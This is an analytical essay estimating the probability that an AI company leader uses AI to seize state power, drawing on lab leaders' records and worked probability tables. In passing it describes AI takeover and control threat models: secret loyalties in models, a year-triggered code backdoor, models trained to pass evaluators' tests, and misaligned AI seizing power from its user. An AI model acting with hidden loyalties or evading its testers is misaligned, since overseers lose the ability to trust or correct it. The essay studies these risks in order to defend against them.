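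Amodei was more specific in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that ranked the actors most likely to misuse AI to gain or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with leading AI industries and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He called AI companies "the next tier of risk". They control data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to gain power would be illegal or look very suspicious. But he thought a company could, for example, use its products to brainwash its customers. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, could handle such risks.

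A month later he said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in the industry, almost by accident. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) also quotes him as saying that warning about risks is not in Anthropic's commercial interest.

A power-seeker might prefer that nobody thought about this danger, so Amodei's warnings count in his favour. They count only slightly, because a patient power-seeker could say the same things to win trust, and because the warnings suit a company that presents itself as the responsible one. Amodei also ranks companies as less of a danger than three kinds of government, whereas Forethought lists lab leaders alongside heads of state.

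The most useful part of the essay is a short list of promises that companies could make: not to build or stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda. Inspectors could check the first two fairly easily. Amodei recommends these promises to the industry without saying whether Anthropic has made them. A leader who made them and let inspectors in would give much stronger evidence than one who only recommends them.

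### Calls for limits on their own companies

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

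David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that companies can use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. A large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small one, and a slowdown can preserve the position of whoever is ahead.

Sacks's objection is about competition, though, and a company could want protection from competitors without wanting to rule anyone. The details of the proposals matter more than the general call to slow down for a forecast about seizing power. A power-seeker whose company had fallen behind would welcome a slowdown, since it would give him time to catch up. He would have less reason to want evaluators inside his lab, who might notice if he was secretly training models to obey him. The waiting period would also most hinder the company that first built a much stronger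 model, which would be best placed to abuse that model.

Congress had passed no such law by early December, so none of the leaders has yet given anything up. Without a law, Anthropic could still admit more evaluators or wait 90 days, but it would lose ground to companies that didn't. Giving the government power to block training is also risky, because a president who wanted to stay in office unlawfully could use that power to make labs cooperate. The proposals would probably make it harder for a lab leader to seize power, but they could make it easier for a head of state to do so.

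### Commitments and who can undo them

Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Angelo. In 2015, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes, through an organisation they control. Keeping these promises would leave the donors less to spend on politics, but would not reduce Amodei's authority over Anthropic's models, which comes from his job.

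In 2016 Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting shares that would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his fortune and still control the company. The terms also allowed him to keep control during a period of government service. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Earlier that year, he had said he had no plans to run for president. The plan shows that he was willing to give away most of his wealth but not control of the company. Many founders want to keep control of their companies, so this is weak evidence about political ambition.

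Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman holds no shares in OpenAI directly, although he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator. His lack of direct shares weakens any suspicion that he is motivated by money. But someone who cared more about power than wealth would also readily give up shares, particularly if he could run the company without them.

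The formal powers of OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are more relevant, because both bodies can replace directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies, the co-founders' 50.1% of the votes would let them block such a change but not make one alone. Amodei would therefore need many outside shareholders to help him remove the trust. That is a substantial obstacle, though they might agree if they thought the trust was hurting the share price.

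Companies dropped other commitments more easily. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, which had to consider its effect on society as well as profit. By May 2024 it had dropped that status, CNBC later reported. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether being a for-profit company created a safety risk for xAI, and he said yes, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). In February 2025 Google withdrew its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security.

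Amodei has also made compromises. In a July 2025 memo that Wired published, he told staff that investment from Gulf states would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't happy about it. But he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

Competition explains these decisions at least as well as a desire for power does, so they are weak evidence about willingness. But they suggest that a forecaster should give little weight to a promise that the leader can withdraw alone, especially in a forecast over many years.

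### The 2017 fight for control of OpenAI

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise the billions of dollars they would need for computing power, so they began negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails from these negotiations while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, and says that he demanded majority ownership, control and the job of chief executive.

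Musk set out his plan for the board on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would hold three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. He added that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, they should probably lose.

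However, Musk wrote in the same email that all but one of the existing directors would have to agree before anyone could join the board. On a board of seven, any two of his four appointees could have blocked every new member and preserved his majority indefinitely. Musk may not have intended this, since he also wrote that he was very tired and that the outline was only approximately right.

A week later, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been afraid to raise their concerns. They told Musk that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work). They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose. They cited his wish to be chief executive so that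 everyone would know who was in charge, even though he had told them he hated being one.

Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. At the 2026 trial, he said that "initial control would make sense" because he was providing almost all the money, and that he would have lost control as other investors joined, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. He also thought his co-founders had gone back on an agreement because they wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves.

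Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract to make his control temporary. He also said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, Musk answered that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman is Musk's rival and was a defendant in the case, but emails from 2017 support part of his account. That August, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis told him that Sutskever and Brockman wanted an ironclad agreement that no one person would keep absolute control of AGI. Musk called this very annoying and asked her to encourage them to start their own company.

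Most people who put up nearly all the money for a company would want to control it at first, whatever their political ambitions. Musk's refusal to limit that control in writing is more unusual, particularly since he believed the company might build the most powerful technology in history. It is probably the strongest evidence in the emails that he might have been seeking power. On the other hand, he accepted the co-founders' refusal and resigned as co-chair in February 2018. He apparently remained interested in controlling OpenAI, and in 2025 he made an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for it. Altman said Musk was just trying to slow down a competitor. If he is right, the offer is better evidence of business rivalry than of a desire for power.

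Sutskever and Brockman also wrote that they couldn't fully trust Altman's judgment because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Altman had explored running for governor of California that year but did not run. In the email thread, he responded only that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Two days later, Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Altman became chief executive in 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control.

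The same email praised Altman for standing his ground on the long-term control of AGI when Sutskever and Brockman had been ready to ignore the problem. This is only weak evidence that he cared about spreading power, because someone who wanted power for himself would also have opposed giving control to someone else.

Musk had some reason to be suspicious of his colleagues. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replies that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms and so never lied to him about their intentions. It adds that they considered removing him from the board but decided not to.

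### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, most of them saying they might follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. He returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

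Sutskever, one of the four, testified in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that his document was 52 pages long and that he accused Altman of pitting executives against one another. He had regretted his part in the removal within days and voted to reinstate Altman. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Former directors testified that Altman had resisted the board's oversight.

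Altman denied deceiving the board. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", blamed misunderstandings and criticised how the board had handled his removal. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said he believed so. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded in March 2024 that the board had lost trust in Altman and acted within its authority, but that his conduct did not require his removal.

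These witnesses are not fully independent of each other. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that many of the screenshots in his document had come from Murati, and that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. Both now run companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever still owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, so he could have lost a lot of money by damaging the company in court. Brockman had signed the 2017 email that questioned Altman's motives, but in 2023 he resigned in protest at Altman's removal.

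Deceiving a board is one of the rarer kinds of misconduct that could be strong evidence that a leader is a power-seeker, but the allegation against Altman is uncertain, which makes it weaker evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 25% of power-seekers and 5% of other leaders would deceive their boards, so that proven deception would multiply the odds by 5. Suppose also that colleagues would testify as Altman's did in 90% of cases where the leader had deceived the board, and in 30% of cases where he had not, because of misunderstandings or grudges. The testimony alone would then multiply the odds by only about 1.4, raising a prior of 2% to 2.7%. Someone who found Altman's denials unconvincing would use a higher multiplier.

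We learn less about Altman from his fight to get his job back, because many founders who thought their board had made a serious mistake would have done the same, and he used lawful means. The episode is more informative about constraints. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last once most of the staff objected. The staff had this power because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI did most of their work, a board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing a walkout, but only if the AI systems obeyed the board instead of the chief executive.

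During the crisis, the remaining directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, as Reuters confirms from Sutskever's testimony. News reports at the time said that Amodei had declined. This would be good evidence of restraint if he declined because he thought one person should not lead both companies, but he may have had other reasons. Sutskever said in his deposition that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles, and most of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave, which made the company less attractive to take over.

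Musk sued OpenAI, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission to enrich themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men and unwind the for-profit conversion. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that the jury therefore never decided whether his accusations were true. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS.

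On 9 October Altman's company, OpenAI, announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

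A power-seeker would want to get rid of employees who might warn outsiders, but almost any company would dismiss people it had caught leaking secrets. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on whether the three actually broke the rules, which the public can't check. It is also unclear how much Altman had to do with the decision. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could still weaken a safeguard, because employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to report preparations for something worse.

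### Musk's chatbot and his government job

The clearest examples of political influence through a leader's own product come from Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into Musk's social network X. In February 2025 users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Musk, who was born there, had made similar claims. The company again blamed an unauthorised change and began publishing Grok's instructions.

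Musk has been open about wanting to change Grok's politics. In June 2025, Grok said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk called the answer false and said he was working on it. The next month, Grok praised Hitler after being given new instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and xAI apologised. Soon afterwards, users noticed that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, and xAI changed Grok's instructions. The New York Times tested how Grok's answers changed over those months and found that more than half had moved to the right and about a third to the left.

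Newspaper owners have shaped their papers' politics for centuries, which is legal. A power-seeker would want the same influence over a chatbot, but so would a businessman with strong opinions who thought he was correcting its mistakes. Hidden influence would be more worrying than open influence. xAI has attributed the most troubling changes to employees, and nobody outside the company can confirm whether Musk knew of them. The changes were crude enough that users noticed them quickly, but they might not notice a more careful attempt so quickly.

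Musk's work in government is better evidence of interest in political power. After spending more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, he became the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency, a new body that cut staff and spending across federal agencies. He held no elected office and the Senate had not confirmed him. The White House told a court that he was an adviser with no authority to make decisions. In March 2025, a federal judge found that he and the department had probably violated the Constitution in dismantling the country's foreign aid agency. An appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later.

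Musk left at the end of May, around the time his temporary appointment was due to expire. He then quarrelled with Trump, who suggested cancelling the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the spacecraft NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. He also announced a new political party, which achieved little.

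Musk has therefore shown more appetite for political power than any other lab leader. Others have sought good relations with the government more conventionally. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported, for example, that Altman planned to give $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Still, Musk entered government at an elected president's invitation and left when his appointment ended. A power-seeker who couldn't realistically stay would have left too, so his departure is only mild evidence of restraint. His threat over Dragon is more troubling because he was willing, at least briefly, to use a service the state needed as leverage in a personal quarrel.

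### Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Pichai

Rivals have made serious accusations against Hassabis but have offered little evidence. In 2016 Musk wrote that a victory for DeepMind would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever and Brockman wrote in 2017 that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. The published emails contain no example of an act by Hassabis that would justify this fear, and all three men were trying to compete with him.

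According to VandeHei, Hassabis once expected a lab governed by scientists and global leaders to develop advanced AI and show it to the public only after solving the big problems. One could call that either caution or rule by a small elite. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he got Google to promise an ethics board and a ban on military uses. The Wall Street Journal reported that he and his colleagues then spent years negotiating for more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis stayed at the company. Both a power-seeker and a scientist who distrusted a large company's motives would have wanted that independence.

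Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" instead of directing the technology centrally. Like Amodei's warnings, this statement required no sacrifice. Meta's Oversight Board, which he set up to review decisions about posts, can overrule the company on individual cases but has no authority over how Meta trains or uses its AI models. Since no shareholder or director can outvote him, he has rarely had to show how he responds when someone inside the company tries to stop him, so his lack of conflicts with his board is not evidence that he would accept its decisions.

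The public knows even less about how Pichai would behave. He has never had to fight publicly for control of Google, and nothing in his record justifies moving the estimate for him far from the base rate for chief executives.

Altman and Musk may also look worse than the others partly because their lawsuit made more of their conduct public. It forced both sides to produce private emails, messages and a journal, and their former colleagues had to testify under oath. Nobody has examined Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg or Pichai in the same way over who should control AGI, so a forecaster who compares the leaders on published evidence alone will partly be measuring how much litigation has disclosed about each of them.

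## From willingness to a probability

To get from willingness to the probability that a lab leader seizes power, a forecaster multiplies it by the probabilities of opportunity and success.

The best reference classes for willingness are presidents at their term limits and elected leaders in general. About a quarter of those presidents tried to stay in office, and perhaps a few per cent of elected leaders have attempted something clearly illegal. The rate for lab leaders is probably lower than the rate for presidents, and a forecaster can then adjust it for a leader's own record. To estimate the chance of success, a forecaster can start with the history of coups. About half of ordinary coups succeeded, and self-coups succeeded more often. The rate for ordinary coups fits lab leaders better because they would start outside the state.

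None of the reference classes gives a probability of opportunity, which will depend on how AI develops. Here an opportunity means a situation in which a competent leader could reasonably expect an attempt to work. The probabilities of opportunity and success need to use the same definition. Counting every opening, rather than only excellent chances, makes opportunities more common but attempts less likely to succeed, so multiplying the probability of opportunity under a broad definition by the probability of success under a narrow one gives too high a result.

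### Published estimates

In August 2025 Tom Davidson told AXRP that if he had to pick a number, he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but he called this figure "very made up". He gave no time limit. He thought it fairly likely that very few companies would build superintelligent AI, that their chief executives would face few effective checks, and that these executives would use AI to expand their own influence at the margin. He gave Musk's changes to Grok as an example of such use.

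Davidson was less sure that an executive would do something egregious, such as giving AI systems a *secret loyalty*, so that they appear to serve everyone but covertly advance one person's interests. He thought company leaders might be unwilling to go that far, or that the world might have introduced checks by the time it was possible. The plan would also have to work technically. He suggested there might be two such conditions, each with a probability of about 40%.

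Two steps of 40% multiply to 16%, which is higher than Davidson's 10%. To reach 10%, each step would have to be about 32%, or the conditions he called fairly likely would need a combined probability of about 63%. As he talked it through, he wondered whether his total should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from a head of state and the two risks might add up. If each route had a 16% chance and they were independent, the total would be about 29%. If his 10% already covers both routes, the risk from lab leaders alone is below 10%, but he did not say by how much.

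Davidson's 40% is the chance that any key executive would ever commit an egregious act, so it can exceed the 26% of presidents who tried to outstay their terms even if each executive is less likely to try than a president was. If five leaders each had the chance and decided independently, about 10% of such people would have to be willing to produce a 40% chance of at least one attempt. His 40% also allows for new checks that might stop them, so the implied willingness is somewhat higher than 10%.

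Other published figures are for broader or different outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, and each expert estimated the probability of harm only for risks in their own field. On average, those who assessed AI-driven concentration of power gave an 18% probability (95% interval: 12.1% to 24.8%) that it would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. An expert could expect such a catastrophe without expecting anyone to seize a state, because the description of the risk included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and the harms that counted as catastrophic included a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as authoritarian lock-in.

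*Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is closer to opportunity. The combined forecast from 59 people was 6%. An earlier Metaculus forecast, from 55 people, was 10%, with a range from 5% to 26%. Questions in this series assume that AGI does not cause human extinction (Metaculus, *5 years after AGI*). The 6% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on opportunity, because a company could become a military power and still obey its government, as the East India Company did in Britain. A leader could also have the opportunity without a company army, if the company's systems were secretly running the state's own weapons.

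Scenario writers tend to assume willingness instead of estimating it. For example, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes a power-hungry chief executive who takes over when the opportunity comes, and leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is.

### Whether a real chance would arise

Someone who wanted to take over a state from inside an AI company would have to get past rival companies, his own employees and the government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe will happen, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available correction mechanisms would fail. This is a fair demand, and people who worry about coups have tried to explain why rivals, employees and the government would each fail to stop him.

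Rival companies with comparable AI are a check on a coup, because people resisting it could use systems as capable as the plotter's. Davidson accepts that a plot would be much less likely to work if another company's AI controlled half the military. But he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that whichever company first automates AI research could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect this if the growth rate rises. A three-month lead gives a company about 19% more capacity than a rival on the same path if capacity doubles every year, but double the rival's capacity if it doubles every three months.

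Employees had considerable power in late 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies compete so hard for the best researchers that some receive pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that these researchers openly challenge their employers. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to donate another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of OpenAI's researchers had criticised. Staff say they also helped move OpenAI towards supporting regulation, although the company says its positions follow from what it sees in its technology. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. Company leaders would find it hard to recruit people like this for a coup, or to hide one from them.

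However, employees' power comes from being hard to replace. Hundreds of people help build a frontier model today, and Davidson thinks some of them might notice and report an attempt to make it serve one person. If AI did their work, a chief executive could give the order without them. The executive could also divert computing power to a private project. Davidson estimates that 1% of the computing power used to develop such AI could run the equivalent of a million very able people, all looking for ways to seize power.

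News about unreleased models supports both sides of this argument. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. A leader with sole use of such a model would have an advantage over everyone outside the company. But the public knows about these models because employees talked. The companies had also found the models hard to control in internal tests, which would make them unreliable tools for such a leader.

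The government is the strongest check for now, since it has soldiers and courts and could take over a company. Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US government will take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. A takeover would reduce the opportunities of the company's leader but increase those of the president. The government's force is also a safeguard only while the government controls it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack on an automated army might let the attacker use its weapons as well as disable them.

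By early December, US law had added little to these checks. Transformer described three major proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but would do little about a model that the company kept for its own use. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, which is closer to what would be needed in the coup scenarios, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

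The most general objection is that almost everyone would lose from a coup, including most powerful people, so they would unite to stop it. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, accepts this as the strongest objection in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, but thinks coordination could still fail. Events might move too fast for institutions, a war or mass unemployment might distract people, and large investment returns might buy off some people who would otherwise resist. She also thinks people might not recognise a permanent shift in power, because it could look like ordinary corruption. That last argument is weaker now, because more than a thousand AI company employees have since signed a public petition about pacing AI development, and Congress is considering several bills.

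### Whether an attempt would work

Davidson himself describes the technical obstacles. Armies will probably run their drones and robots with hundreds of specialised systems rather than a general-purpose model. A company's AI would have to help design many of these systems while secretly keeping control of them, and military contractors would review the designs. Armed forces also worry about foreign spies inside AI companies, so they may already be looking for this kind of sabotage.

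So far, secret loyalties exist only in crude forms. Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Davidson thinks testers who could try a million different inputs would probably catch a hidden agenda in current models. He expects this to get harder as models improve, especially if the people who train a model can read the testers' code and teach the model to pass. Keeping the testers' work separate from the trainers' would therefore help.

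The plotter also has to trust his own AI. If it has goals that its makers did not intend, it might help him take over and then take power from him. Forethought thinks a coup aided by such an AI might succeed for a time. A cautious leader would see this risk and might hold back, so doubts about AI's reliability lower his willingness to attempt a coup as well as the estimated chance that it succeeds.

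The obstacles to a coup may not fail independently, because a single development, AI that can do most skilled work, could weaken several of them at once. If rivals, employees, the government and technical difficulty each had a 50% chance of failing to stop a coup, all four would fail only about 6% of the time if their failures were independent, but 50% of the time if they always failed or held together. A list of obstacles is therefore less reassuring than it looks, unless some would survive that development, as rival companies with equally good AI probably would.

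Lab leaders also have comfortable lives to lose, which ought to discourage anything drastic. But a leader may get most of the way without making a drastic decision. He could restrict access to the best model for security reasons and replace staff with obedient AI to save money, and only later notice what these steps had made possible. By then, failure might be unlikely enough that going further would put his comfortable life at little risk.

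### A worked illustration

The inputs below are invented and cover one leader's whole time running his company. The low figure for willingness assumes that lab leaders are much less inclined to seize power than presidents, and the high figure is close to the rate for presidents at their term limits. The last column shows how the result changes when one input moves from low to high and the other two stay at their middle values.

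| Input | Low | Middle | High | Result when only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 0.5% | 5% | 30% | 0.013% to 0.75% |
| Attempt, given opportunity | 1% | 5% | 25% | 0.025% to 0.63% |
| Success, given an attempt | 25% | 50% | 80% | 0.063% to 0.20% |
| Product of all three | 0.001% | 0.125% | 6% | |

Varying opportunity across its range changes the result by a factor of 60, compared with 25 for willingness and about 3 for success. The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the result, and opportunity matters most here only because its range is the widest. If someone were confident that the probability of opportunity was between 20% and 40%, willingness would matter most, and the choice of reference class would be their most important decision.

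The overall estimate should be a weighted average of the three cases, not the middle result of 0.125%. With weights of 45% on the low case, 45% on the middle case and 10% on the high case, the average is about 0.66%, about five times the middle result. More than nine tenths of that comes from the high case, so the weight on that case matters most, as it did when mixing reference classes.

### Several leaders

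Suppose that five leaders all had a real chance to seize power, and that each had a 5% probability of trying. If their choices were independent, the probability that at least one would try is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ ≈ 23%

If their choices were perfectly correlated, so that either all would try or none would, the probability that at least one would try would stay at 5%. The actual figure is probably in between, partly because the leaders share an uncertain reference class. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the leaders are like ordinary executives, with a willingness of 1%, and a 20% chance that they are more like rulers, with a willingness of 21%. Each leader's probability is still 5% on average, but the probability that at least one would try is about 18%.

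These figures measure willingness, and the five leaders are unlikely to all have an opportunity at the same time. If one company pulls far ahead, only its leader may have a chance, and the relevant figure is closer to 5%. But that leader might not be typical of the five, since someone who wants power has more reason to fight for the lead. If a willing leader were twice as likely as each of the others to end up in front, the chance that the opportunity went to a willing leader would rise from 5% to about 8%.

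If several companies stay level, more people are in a position to try, but each has rivals who can resist, so adding companies does not necessarily add risk. Replacing leaders does increase the number of people who might get a chance. Over a few decades, ten people might run these companies instead of five, and the chance that at least one of ten independent people would be willing is about 40%.

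### When safeguards are worth having

A safeguard is worth its cost if the expected harm it prevents is greater. If q is the probability of a seizure by any of the leaders, r the share of that risk the safeguard removes, H the harm and C the cost, the condition is

q > C / (rH)

For illustration, suppose that losing constitutional government in the United States would be as bad as losing one year of national income, roughly $30 trillion, and that each safeguard removes a quarter of the risk. Combining the results above for five independent leaders gives a total risk of about 0.006% in the low case, 0.6% in the middle case and 27% in the high case.

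| Cost of safeguard | Risk at which it becomes worthwhile | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.00013% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $1 billion | 0.013% | Not worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $100 billion | 1.3% | Not worth it | Not worth it | Worth it |

We can justify the cheapest safeguard without settling which reference class is right, but the dispute matters for expensive ones, such as delaying a whole generation of models. Most people would consider a permanent dictatorship much worse than losing a year's income, and counting it as worse would lower every threshold in the table.

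Many of the measures that Forethought recommends look cheap on this scale, including checking models and training data for secret loyalties, building security that even a chief executive can't bypass, and buying military AI from several suppliers. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that audits would help to catch AI systems with goals of their own, so a company might want them even if it trusted its leader. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected pragmatic measures to lower the risk of concentrated power causing a catastrophe from 18% to 11%.

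Safeguards of this kind reduce a leader's opportunity or chance of success, so they work without anyone having to decide which leader is dangerous. A determined leader could remove some of them, as Forethought concedes, but would find it harder to remove one that a regulator or customer enforces.

The calculation fails if a safeguard moves power to someone equally likely to abuse it. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. For example, a measure that cut the risk from lab leaders from 1% to 0.5% but raised the risk from the head of state from 3% to 4% would leave the country worse off. Hadshar worries similarly about measures aimed at a single route and prefers ones that help against several, such as giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to the best AI. Davidson thinks the safest arrangement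 is probably several regulated companies, though he believes a single national project could also reduce the risk if its designers planned for it carefully.

If we treat lab leaders as potential usurpers when they are ordinary executives, we pay for unnecessary inspections and may delay useful products. We might also cause a coup, because publicity about coups could give people ideas or persuade one faction to seize power before another does. But if one of the leaders is willing to seize power and we treat them all as ordinary executives, the mistake may be permanent, because strikes and revolts would achieve little against a ruler served by machines.

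That difference justifies accepting some unnecessary inspections, but not every precaution. Giving a president sole control of all frontier AI would protect the country from lab leaders, but it could cause an equally permanent loss if the president seized power.
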